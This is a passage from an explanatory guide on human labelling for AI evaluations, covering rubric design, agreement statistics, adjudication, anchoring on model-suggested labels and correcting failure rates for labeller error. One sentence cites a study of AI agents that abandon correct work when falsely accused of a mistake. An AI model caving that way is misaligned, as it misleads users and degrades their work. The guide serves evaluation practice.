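On these scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly the agreement expected by chance. The second row uses a slightly different statistic from the other two. Individual lay raters agreed very little with each other, and hardly at all on endorsing. Averaging their scores cancelled some of the noise, but the majority still marked only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked. On soothing, they often saw comfort where the experts saw none.

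The lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful whether the model played a friend or a therapist (averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), even though the friend endorsed more and reframed less. A company that asked customers or crowdworkers to rate these replies would have missed this difference.

The experts are a weak standard for endorsing, though, because there were only two of them and their agreement of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The study is better evidence that lay people miss what experts agree on than that experts are right about everything else. It also concerns a subtle quality, and lay raters would presumably do better at spotting a refund to the wrong card. But they could easily pass a polite, fluent refusal that quotes last year's policy.

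### When to outsource

Husain and Shankar call outsourcing error analysis "usually a big mistake". They argue in *AI Evals* that outsiders label superficially because a rubric can't hold everything an expert knows about the product and its users. Without that shared background, they may also create more disagreements than they settle. A team that doesn't read its system's failures loses much of its chance to learn how to fix them.

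Husain and Shankar would let outsiders do the work in three cases. Outsiders can do mechanical tasks, such as checking that an email address is valid, once the team itself has worked out the rubric. They can also do tasks that need skill but no knowledge of the product, such as translation. Finally, a company can hire outside experts to serve as its in-house experts, as the flashcard service AnkiHub did when it paid fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical search system. If experts are short of time, Husain and Shankar would rather have them study a small, varied set of traces carefully than have outsiders skim thousands. They also suggest asking an expert to think aloud while reviewing a few cases, since an hour of this can reveal rules the expert would not have thought to write down.

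This advice applies more strongly to the discovery sample, which is for learning, than to the confirmation sample. Outsiders still don't know about the courier's depot when they label the confirmation sample, but their independence matters more there.

Hiring more outsiders per case helps less than one might expect. At Pinterest, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compared content reviewers with specialists whose labels served as the reference. A majority vote of three reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports similar gains from a majority of three trained, non-expert professional reviewers, of 3.4 and 2.7 points in two policy areas. (These are in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.)

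If three reviewers were each right 85% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time, a gain of nine points. Tian and colleagues don't give the accuracy of a single reviewer, so the smaller gain could mean that the reviewers were already very good or that they tended to get the same cases wrong. Tian and colleagues warn about this second pattern, in which reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, and recommend retraining all the reviewers on the part of the policy they have misread.

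### Running the labelling

Suppose the retailer chooses refund agents to label the confirmation sample, with the lawyer and a fraud specialist helping on the 80 high-risk cases. It drafts the rubric from the discovery sample, and someone should then check the rubric for gaps before labellers use it. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of the instructions that language-technology researchers gave to human evaluators, which found at least one flaw in 77% of them. Common flaws included ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases. Under the retailer's rubric, labellers count the return period from delivery if delivery was late, but the rubric doesn't define "late" for a parcel that arrived in two parts.

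Different people can write the rubric and apply it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts set the standards and a largely separate group of experts labels the replies. This saves the most expensive experts' time and tests whether the rubric makes sense to people who didn't help write it.

Next, the labellers practise on about 20 shared cases from the discovery sample. Each labels all 20 alone, and then they compare answers and fix the rubric wording that caused each difference. They repeat this with another 20 cases at a time until they mostly agree. Some of the practice cases should have answers that a domain expert has already settled, because labellers who share a bad habit will agree from the start and comparing their answers won't reveal it. No practice case should come from the confirmation sample. The retailer then freezes the rubric and decides how to settle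 later disagreements before it knows which way any of them would move the result.

In the real round, labellers can't see each other's verdicts, and they don't discuss cases until everyone has finished. Otherwise, a confident colleague can sway another labeller, and their two labels may reflect only one person's judgement. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) advises that clinicians should also not see a model judge's score or confidence on their first pass.

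If the retailer wants to compare the assistant with its human agents, labellers also shouldn't know whether a person or the assistant produced each output. The retailer can mix the two sets of cases, put them in the same layout and remove names and signatures. Labellers may still recognise the author from the style. When Chi and colleagues' lay raters guessed which of three roles the model had been playing, they were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The retailer can ask its labellers to guess too, and treat the comparison with more caution if they are usually right.

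Everything a labeller needs should be on one screen. For a refund request, that means the conversation, the order record as it stood that day, the policy then in force, the courier's dates and the payment tool's response. A labeller who has to open three other programs to find the delivery date will eventually stop looking. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that does this when it hands a conversation to a support agent, showing the customer's question, the AI's attempted reply and the retrieved sources. *AI Evals* recommends familiar formats, keyboard shortcuts and a progress count, with long tool outputs collapsed by default. Non-engineers also find outcomes easier to judge than mechanics, so the question of whether the customer got the right refund should come before any questions about tool calls.

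Labellers' standards drift over a long job, because they get tired or see so many bad replies that a mediocre one starts to look fine. To detect this, the retailer can show each labeller 20 of the early cases again near the end, mixed in with new ones, and count only the first verdicts towards the failure rate. If a labeller changes five of the 20 verdicts and the changes go both ways, the labeller is probably just unsure about borderline cases. If all five go from fail to pass, the labeller's standard has probably slipped, because five random changes would all go that way only 3% of the time (0.5^5). The cases should also be in random order. If all the fraud cases came last, nobody could tell whether a change in the verdicts was due to tired labellers or harder cases.

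The purpose of cases with known answers is to catch people who aren't paying attention or haven't understood the task. In the labelling experiment described below, each person's batch of 20 included two of these cases, and people got 11.6% of them wrong.

Finally, labellers record a reason for each verdict, naming the criterion and the evidence. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies AI agents that spoil correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake, and its protocol requires two experts to quote the message or tool call that supports each label. Written reasons make it possible to see when labellers reach the same verdict on different grounds. For example, two of a retailer's refund staff might both fail the same refusal, one because the parcel came late and the other because the reply was curt, when only the first reason counts as a failure under the retailer's rubric.

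### The pull of a suggested answer

An AI model can label the cases first and people can then correct its labels, which seems faster than having people judge from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers. Five people read each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and marked which themes it contained. Some saw only the quote, and others also saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4.

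People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. But they felt more confident. Adding suggestions raised the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's from an average of 40% to between 81% and 87%, and telling people that the labels came from an AI didn't remove the effect. People applied one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, to 19 quotes instead of four.

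Schroeder and colleagues then used the two sets of human labels to grade the same GPT-4 answers. The average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. An auditor who used the second set as reference labels would have reported much better performance, and could have cited five human reviewers per case as support.

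People follow suggestions partly because disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI applications, aims to make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing. It shows reviewers a model's proposed label but makes them pick their own from a list instead of clicking "approve". This is better than an approve button but probably not enough, because many of Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers also had to select every label themselves and still followed the suggestions. Bias towards the model's suggestions is most harmful here because Kaleidoscope then uses the reviewers' labels to decide whether its model judges are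 accurate.

However, the suggestions may have made the labels better. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers by what they say, a model found several examples that human annotators had missed. Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of opinion, so Schroeder and colleagues couldn't settle whether GPT-4 or the unaided crowd was closer to the truth. Their annotators were crowdworkers, and experts may be harder to sway.

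One way to answer the objection is to score people against labels made independently of the model. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI model's help. The students' scores rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with help when measured against labels from the public archive used to train the model. But a student who copied a mistake the model had learned from the archive would count as correct. The researchers therefore asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the X-rays afresh. The panel found 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students improved from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance.

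Dropping nearly half the images made any real benefit harder to detect, and Baltay and colleagues accept that the panel may grade more strictly than the archive's readers did. Still, most of the apparent benefit had come from images for which the panel wouldn't give a definite grade.

The students had recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the model's, but the scores above are for their final answers. A first judgement therefore protects an audit only if the audit uses it. The retailer can show agents the model's verdict after they have saved their own, to find failures they overlooked, but it should keep both labels and report how many changed. It should do this on all the cases or a random share, because if agents reconsider only the cases where the model disagrees, their labels can only move towards the model's verdicts.

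The assistant's own reply is a suggested answer too. An agent who reads "Your return was 12 days late, so we can't offer a refund" may start looking for reasons to agree. For policy exceptions, the screen could first show only the request, the order and the policy, and reveal the assistant's decision after the agent has entered what the customer is due. This takes longer, but the retailer has only 120 of these cases.

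### A public-sector example

A Brazilian government project followed much of this protocol but used its reference labels for roughly six months before anyone checked them systematically. The project, Brasil Participativo, is a website where citizens propose public policies, and by 2025 it had received more than 42,000 proposals. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) describes how its developers sorted them by topic. Because experts were scarce, the team had an AI model assign 10,186 proposals to 36 categories, which took about an hour and a half, and used the model's labels as the reference.

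For the check, a script drew 200 proposals, stratified by category. Three experts each received a copy with the model's labels masked. They worked separately, couldn't use automated tools, and could mark a proposal as ambiguous or as fitting no category. At least two experts chose the same category for 159 of the proposals. The model's label matched theirs on 80 of those, about half.

Hiding the model's labels from the experts made this result possible. If the experts had been correcting those labels instead, they might well have left many unchanged, and the team could have gone on trusting labels that were wrong about half the time.

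The other 41 proposals had no majority. In 13 of them, the three experts chose three different categories. The remaining 28 lacked a full set of labels, presumably because at least one expert marked them as ambiguous or as fitting no category. Two of the experts agreed closely with each other, while the third agreed much less with either. Ferreira and Rocha describe written instructions but no practice on shared cases. Such practice might have revealed early that one expert was reading the categories differently.

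Nobody adjudicated the 41 proposals, so the team left them out when it graded the model. Ferreira and Rocha think this may have made the model's labels look more reliable than they are. That seems likely, because a proposal that divides three experts is probably hard for a model too. The model's accuracy on the full sample would have been 40% if it had been wrong on all 41, and 60.5% if it had been right on all of them.

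## When experts disagree

Refund agents will sometimes disagree, as the three experts in the Brazilian project did. Before the retailer decides whose verdict to use, it needs to know how much and why its labellers disagree.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two agents label the same 100 requests:

| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A passes** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **Agent A fails** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
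| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 requests, which sounds good. But most of the replies are fine, so two agents who passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each agent passes 93% of the requests. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a request 86.5% of the time (0.93²) and both would fail it 0.5% of the time (0.07²), so they would agree 87% of the time by chance.

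kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so 0.23 is poor. The table shows that both agents failed only two of the 12 requests that at least one of them failed. They agree about good replies but hardly at all about failures, which are what the audit is meant to count.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. The agents might label a targeted batch of 100 requests in which both pass 45, both fail 45 and they split on ten. They would again agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.80. A high kappa on a discovery sample full of failures is therefore weak evidence that labellers will agree on the confirmation sample.

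Kappa is also imprecise when failures are rare. Its standard error is roughly √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), which is 0.23 for the 100 requests, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The retailer should publish the whole table next to the kappa so that readers can see how few failures it is based on.

Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when nearly every case is a failure. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to provoke chatbots into harmful counselling and has a model judge rate the damage. To check the judge, two experts independently marked 100 dialogues as harmful or not. The judge agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, depending on the comparison, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 and was lowest in the comparison with the highest raw agreement.

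The published percentages for that comparison imply that the judge and the expert both called 75 of the 91 dialogues harmful and four safe, and disagreed on the other 12. They would have agreed on 80% by chance. Of the nine dialogues the expert considered safe, the judge agreed on only four. Lee and colleagues call the overall match "strong alignment", which is fair for the harmful dialogues but not for the safe ones.

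Researchers use related measures for larger groups of labellers and for scores. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with ratings on a scale. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases, rather than from differences between labellers or random error.

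Alpha can be low even when most cases have a majority answer. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 310 of 336 multiple-choice questions about research papers (92%), yet alpha was 0.34. A majority is easy to reach, since at least two of three people picking at random from four options would match 62.5% of the time.

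### Psychiatrists who barely agreed and clinicians who did

Two studies from 2026 reached very different results on almost the same subject, how well chatbots respond to people in mental distress.

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.40 is poor agreement. Agreement was worst on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation between scores was 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

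In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could discourage them from doing so. Psychiatrist C looked for attention to the user's culture and for honesty about what an AI can't do.

The experts differed most on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". C, who wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

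Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a rubric called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations, in which an AI model played the user. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation by filling in a form with 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The answers determined one of four ratings on each of five dimensions, from "Best Practice" to "High Potential for Harm", with "Not Relevant" for conversations that showed no risk. The clinicians' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

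Any two of these clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, less than the 87% in MHSafeEval. But they used all four ratings fairly often, so chance would have produced only about 28% agreement.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company, three per conversation |
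| Material | 360 single replies on many conditions | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, all testing the handling of suicide risk |
| Rubric | A general description of each score | 30 concrete items |
| Scale | 1 to 5 on eight factors | Four ratings on five dimensions |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Agreement | Intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30 | Alpha of 0.77 |

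The choice of statistic explains little of the gap, because Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha, and it was 0.15 for all factors together. The two studies differed in almost every other way, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The concrete items probably helped, but the clinicians in the second study all worked for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed the researchers and developed the rubric. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and attitudes to risk may have inflated the agreement. For example, clinicians who have learned the same rule about when to mention a crisis line will agree on it even if the rule is bad.

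The subject of suicide risk doesn't by itself explain the disagreement, since one group of clinicians agreed on it fairly well. Qualifications and a calibration session aren't enough to produce agreement, since the psychiatrists had both and still disagreed. Longer training doesn't guarantee it either. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

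A better test would change one thing at a time. Clinicians from several employers could apply the 30 items to the same 90 conversations. The three psychiatrists could also re-rate their 360 replies using a list of concrete items instead of scores from 1 to 5.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views, which no rubric could reconcile. The interviews support this, but the rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. A score of 2 for boundaries meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which left no obvious score for a reply that had no disclaimer but didn't overstep. Scoring disclaimers and overstepping as separate yes-or-no items might have narrowed the gap between A and C.

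In the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high harm scores would mean that C saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues read them the opposite way, as a sign that C saw more danger than the other raters. C's scores on these factors also averaged above 4.7, so they varied little. An intraclass correlation falls when cases are much alike, just as kappa falls when nearly every case passes.

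Concrete items have a drawback too. In VERA-MH, the most serious item sets the rating for the whole dimension, so a difference over one item can move a conversation from the best rating to the worst. This was the most common kind of disagreement, making up 27.5% of the total.

### Telling an unclear rubric from a difference in values

Labellers can also disagree because the case lacks the facts they need. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, studied cognitive distortions in messages that people had written to therapists. A cognitive distortion is a biased pattern of thought, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. The researchers took 101 messages for which an earlier human label and GPT-4's label conflicted, and asked three psychology experts which label was right, without saying where each came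 from.

The experts split almost evenly between the human and the GPT-4 labels. Their overall agreement, measured with a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.20. Two agreed moderately with each other (0.44), but the third agreed little with either (0.16 and 0.11) and rejected both labels in 45% of cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the others.

Agreement was low partly because the researchers had picked only messages that were already in dispute. But Sharma and colleagues also noticed that many of the writers described events and feelings without saying what they thought about them. A therapist would have asked, but three experts who can't ask have to guess, and more discussion between them won't reveal what the writer thought.

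Experts may disagree more often because information is missing than because their views differ deeply. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed doctors' verdicts on AI replies to health questions. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. The identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variation. Most of the rest (82%) was specific to individual cases and unexplained, so it could include anything from careless mistakes to strong opinions about a single reply.

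Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, choose how to improve judgements of an item by measuring separately how unsure each person is about it and how far people's judgements differ. People who are unsure get more context, while people who are sure but differ discuss the item and write a guideline. They tried this on two tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Context reduced ambiguity by 21% and 26% respectively among the most ambiguous tenth of items, and the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% and 11% among the most disputed tenth.

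Applying the same remedy to every item worked less well. Adding context to all of them increased disagreement by 2% and 4%, perhaps because people who had been unsure formed firm but differing opinions. The retailer can use the idea with little effort by having agents mark each verdict as sure or unsure.

| Cause | Typical sign | Refund example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A labeller withdraws the verdict on seeing the evidence | An agent misread the delivery date | Correct the label |
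| Missing information | Labellers are unsure and guess at the same fact | The courier's record has no delivery date | Find the fact, or report the case as undecided |
| Unclear rubric | Labellers are sure but read a word differently | A parcel arrived in two parts, and only one part was late | Define the word and relabel every case it affects |
| Different values | Labellers accept the same facts and wording but want different outcomes | A bereaved customer sent a parcel back 20 days late | Have the person responsible for the policy choose, or report both results |

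The last two causes are the hardest to tell apart, because both can make one labeller consistently stricter than another. Jafari and colleagues treat consistent differences as evidence of different outlooks, but labellers who apply different definitions can produce them too. In a study of eye disease, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye. Some of them referred patients with fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina, although the protocol said one (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head). Once they noticed this, they went back to the protocol's limit and reassessed the photographs.

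A practical test is to write a rule that would settle the disputed case and have both labellers apply it to ten new cases of the same kind. If they now agree, the rubric was unclear. If both understand the rule but one still thinks it gives the wrong result, they differ about values. For example, the retailer might write that the return period for a split delivery starts when the last part arrives. Two agents who had only read "late" differently will probably accept this. No definition of "late" will settle the disagreement about the bereaved customer, because one agent puts equal treatment first and the other compassion.

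Someone with authority over the refund policy should settle such a question, rather than a majority vote of the labellers, because it's a decision about how the company treats its customers. Preferably, that person should decide without knowing how the decision will change the failure rate. The new rule then applies to every relevant case, including those on which the labellers agreed, since they may have agreed for a reason that the rule rejects.

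If the dispute first comes up in the confirmation sample, the retailer should settle it by the method it set beforehand and report how many cases it settled this way. If it adopted a new criterion, it would again have to draw new cases.

### One expert, a panel or a range of views

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to avoid conflicting labels by appointing one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final word on quality. Others can still give advice. If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction, they suggest that the product may be trying to do too much. They accept that a company working in several fields or cultures may need more labellers. If those labellers still disagree after fixing the rubric and relabelling, an expert decides and records the reason.

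The VERA-MH study lends this some support. One of the three raters for each conversation was a psychologist, whose rating matched the panel's final label on 443 of 450 judgements, so adding the other two clinicians changed seven labels. A match was more likely because the psychologist's vote counted towards the majority, but the psychologist was the dissenter in only seven of 113 two-to-one splits. If all three raters had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so in about 38.

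The risk of relying on a single expert is that nobody can see what that expert gets wrong, and the choice of expert can decide the result. If a team had set a pass mark of 3 on Jafari and colleagues' boundaries scores, psychiatrist A would have passed almost every reply, while psychiatrist C would have failed at least 92%. A single expert suits features where the organisation is entitled to set its own standard, such as a drafting tool that must follow a house style or an assistant that applies the company's refund policy. Even then, a second person should label a random share of the cases to show how much the result depends on the first.

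Medical researchers more often use a panel. Krause and colleagues list the usual methods: a majority vote of three or more graders, a senior grader who settles disputes between two others, or discussion until everyone agrees. Few people had compared these methods when Krause and colleagues tested them on diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Their three specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

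The specialists working alone caught 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified by the consensus. Their majority vote caught 88%, and discussion added the remaining 12%. In a discussion, someone who has noticed a tiny bleed can point it out to colleagues who might otherwise outvote them. Krause and colleagues examined the errors in a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. The most common error was missing a microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel (36%). Dust spots and other image artefacts accounted for another 20%.

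These figures probably overstate the quality of the consensus slightly, because the graders were compared with a standard they had written themselves. A persuasive or senior colleague can also win a discussion while being wrong. Still, adjudication works best in cases like this, where the evidence is there to be found in the picture, as it is with a contract clause, a dose in a patient's record or a refund to the wrong card.

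*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a careful process for resolving disagreements. Two annotators answered questions about cancer patients from their records. When they disagreed, a senior haematologist reviewed both answers, with their evidence and comments, and could choose one or give a third. If one annotator had declined to answer, the haematologist checked the other's answer instead of accepting it by default. Each disagreement was also assigned to one of five categories. But the haematologist saw only cases without direct agreement, so a mistake that both annotators made would have gone uncorrected. An auditor can guard against this by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of agreed cases, without saying which they are.

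The choice of adjudicator affects the result. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical text, compared adjudication by medical experts and fact checkers. Both groups changed some labels, and the measured precision of the original annotators varied notably depending on which group adjudicated. The groups judged different samples, which may explain some of the difference.

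*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes three urologists who applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The AI's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference. This is a good reason to follow the guidance, cited in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), to use the term "reference standard" rather than "ground truth" when labels are uncertain.

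Jafari and colleagues reject adjudication for work like theirs. They argue that it assumes a correct answer that discussion can uncover, and that long discussions may only teach experts to conform. They think averaging is no better, because averaging one psychiatrist's 4 and another's 2 gives a 3, which reflects neither person's judgement. They propose having experts declare their approach before they start, then keeping each set of ratings separate.

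Suppose three experts judge 100 replies. All three fail four of them, two fail another six, and only one fails another ten. The failure rate is 4% if a failure needs all three experts, 10% by majority vote and 20% if one objection is enough. If the release threshold is 5%, the system passes only under the first rule. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes measures that score a system directly against the spread of labels. A reply that two of three experts fail would count as two-thirds of a failure, which gives a rate of 11.3% here.

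Keeping the full range of expert labels is most useful for features that serve people with differing needs, such as a mental health chatbot or a tool that moderates comments in several countries. Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts disagree about a reply, the disagreement should trigger human review or more cautious behaviour. For a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, they would give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose.

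Somebody still has to decide whether to release the feature, and a range from 4% to 20% isn't enough to settle that. The organisation should choose the voting rule before labelling, and where a failure could kill someone, there is a strong argument for letting one well-founded objection count. Keeping every view can also make plain mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence, look like differences in philosophy, so slips and rubric problems need fixing first.

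A single feature can need more than one of these methods. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* distinguishes between items on a rubric for AI-written medical notes. A note either kept the emergency instruction or lost it, so disagreement means someone made an error, and adjudication should correct it. Clinicians can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough, so the evaluation should record the difference. Auditors therefore need to measure agreement for each criterion, since the same people can agree well on one and poorly on another, as the two experts in the study by Chi and colleagues did.

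Most of the retailer's criteria concern facts or its own policy, so it can use two agents and have a senior agent settle their disagreements. Suppose that on the 120 policy exceptions, both agents fail eight, both pass 102, and they split on ten. Kappa is 0.57. The senior agent marks four of the ten as failures, which gives the 12 failures and the 10% rate used so far. If all ten had passed, the assistant's overall failure rate would have been 3.8%, and if all ten had failed, it would have been 4.9%. The retailer should report this range next to its estimate of 4.25%. These disputes alone can't push the estimate over the 5% limit, but they could bring it within about 0.1 percentage points of it.

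## How label errors change the measured result

Having a senior agent settle disagreements doesn't catch the cases that both agents got wrong. Suppose the refund assistant's true failure rate is 4.25%, meaning that a perfectly careful judge applying the frozen criteria would fail 850 of the replies to a month's 20,000 requests. The rate real labellers report depends on how many of those 850 they catch and how many of the 19,150 good replies they fail by mistake.

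### From the true rate to the reported rate

Labellers catch a share of the real failures equal to their sensitivity, and wrongly fail a share of the good replies equal to 1 minus their specificity. Adding the two gives:

observed failure rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose strict labellers catch 80% of failures and wrongly fail 2% of good replies. In a month's requests they would find 680 real failures and add 383 false ones:

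0.0425 × 0.80 + 0.9575 × 0.02 = 5.3%

The assistant meets the 5% threshold, but the retailer would hold it back. Lenient labellers who catch 60% of failures and never fail a good reply would report 510 failures, or 2.6%. Lenient labelling is more dangerous because it would produce a reported failure rate below 5% for any assistant whose true rate is below 8.3% (5% ÷ 0.60).

Because good replies outnumber failures by more than 22 to 1, a one-point drop in specificity raises the observed failure rate by almost one point, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.04 points. To measure this rate accurately, the retailer should first make sure its labellers don't fail good replies, even though a missed failure may do customers more harm.

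Labelling more cases only narrows the interval around the wrong number. These are the 95% intervals for simple random samples:

| Cases labelled | Strict labellers | Lenient labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.1% to 7.5% | 1.0% to 4.1% |
| 5,000 | 4.7% to 5.9% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| 20,000 | 5.0% to 5.6% | 2.3% to 2.8% |

With 400 cases, the strict labellers' interval still contains the true rate of 4.25%. With 5,000 it doesn't.

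### Correcting the reported rate

A retailer that knows its labellers' sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the strict labellers, the corrected rate is (0.05315 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03315 ÷ 0.78 = 4.25%. Dividing by 0.78 also raises the standard error, from 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points with 400 cases.

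The correction is sometimes small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a scanner that looks for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. In a set of 200 add-ons checked by hand, the scanner caught 52 of the 63 flawed ones and passed 129 of the 137 safe ones. The correction raised the estimated share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. If only 4.25% of the add-ons had been flawed, the same scanner would have reported about 9%.

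The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the strict labellers' specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be 3.0%; at 99%, it would be 5.5%. A one-point error in specificity can therefore decide whether the system is released. A ten-point error in sensitivity matters less, giving a corrected rate of 3.8% to 4.9%.

A COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. About 1.5% of people tested positive, and the test's estimated false-positive rate was 0.5%. The 95% interval ran from 1.1% to 2.0% without accounting for the test's errors. One standard method in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) widened it to between 0.2% and 3.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) shows that a true rate near zero remained plausible,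 because false positives might have accounted for most of the positive results.

If the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. Analysts usually replace a negative result with zero, which raises the average estimate. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the estimator was generally unbiased, but it overestimated the rate when the true rate was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less. A retailer whose labellers wrongly fail one good reply in 20 would be in this range if no more than 5% of its replies were bad.

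The correction also can't recover missed failures when the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that passed every conversation in a batch from an AI agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in those conversations. When the observed failure rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the checker's sensitivity.

### Estimating the labellers' error rates

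The retailer can check how accurate its labellers are by having more careful judges recheck some of the cases. Suppose refund agents label 2,000 random requests, failing 106 and passing 1,894. The lawyer and a senior agent then judge all 106 failed cases again, mixed with a random 300 of the passed cases. They see all the evidence but not the agents' verdicts, and they discuss each case until they agree. They confirm 68 of the 106 failures and find three more among the 300 passed cases.

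Three in 300 is 1%, so the agents probably missed about 19 failures among the 1,894 passed cases. That makes 87 failures in all, or 4.35% of cases. The agents' sensitivity is 68 ÷ 87, or 78%, and their specificity is 98%. An analyst who forgot to scale up from the sample of 300 would count only 71 failures and calculate the sensitivity as 68 ÷ 71, or 96%.

This design gives a corrected failure rate without the Rogan–Gladen formula. The retailer needs the formula only if the same agents later label more cases of the same kind.

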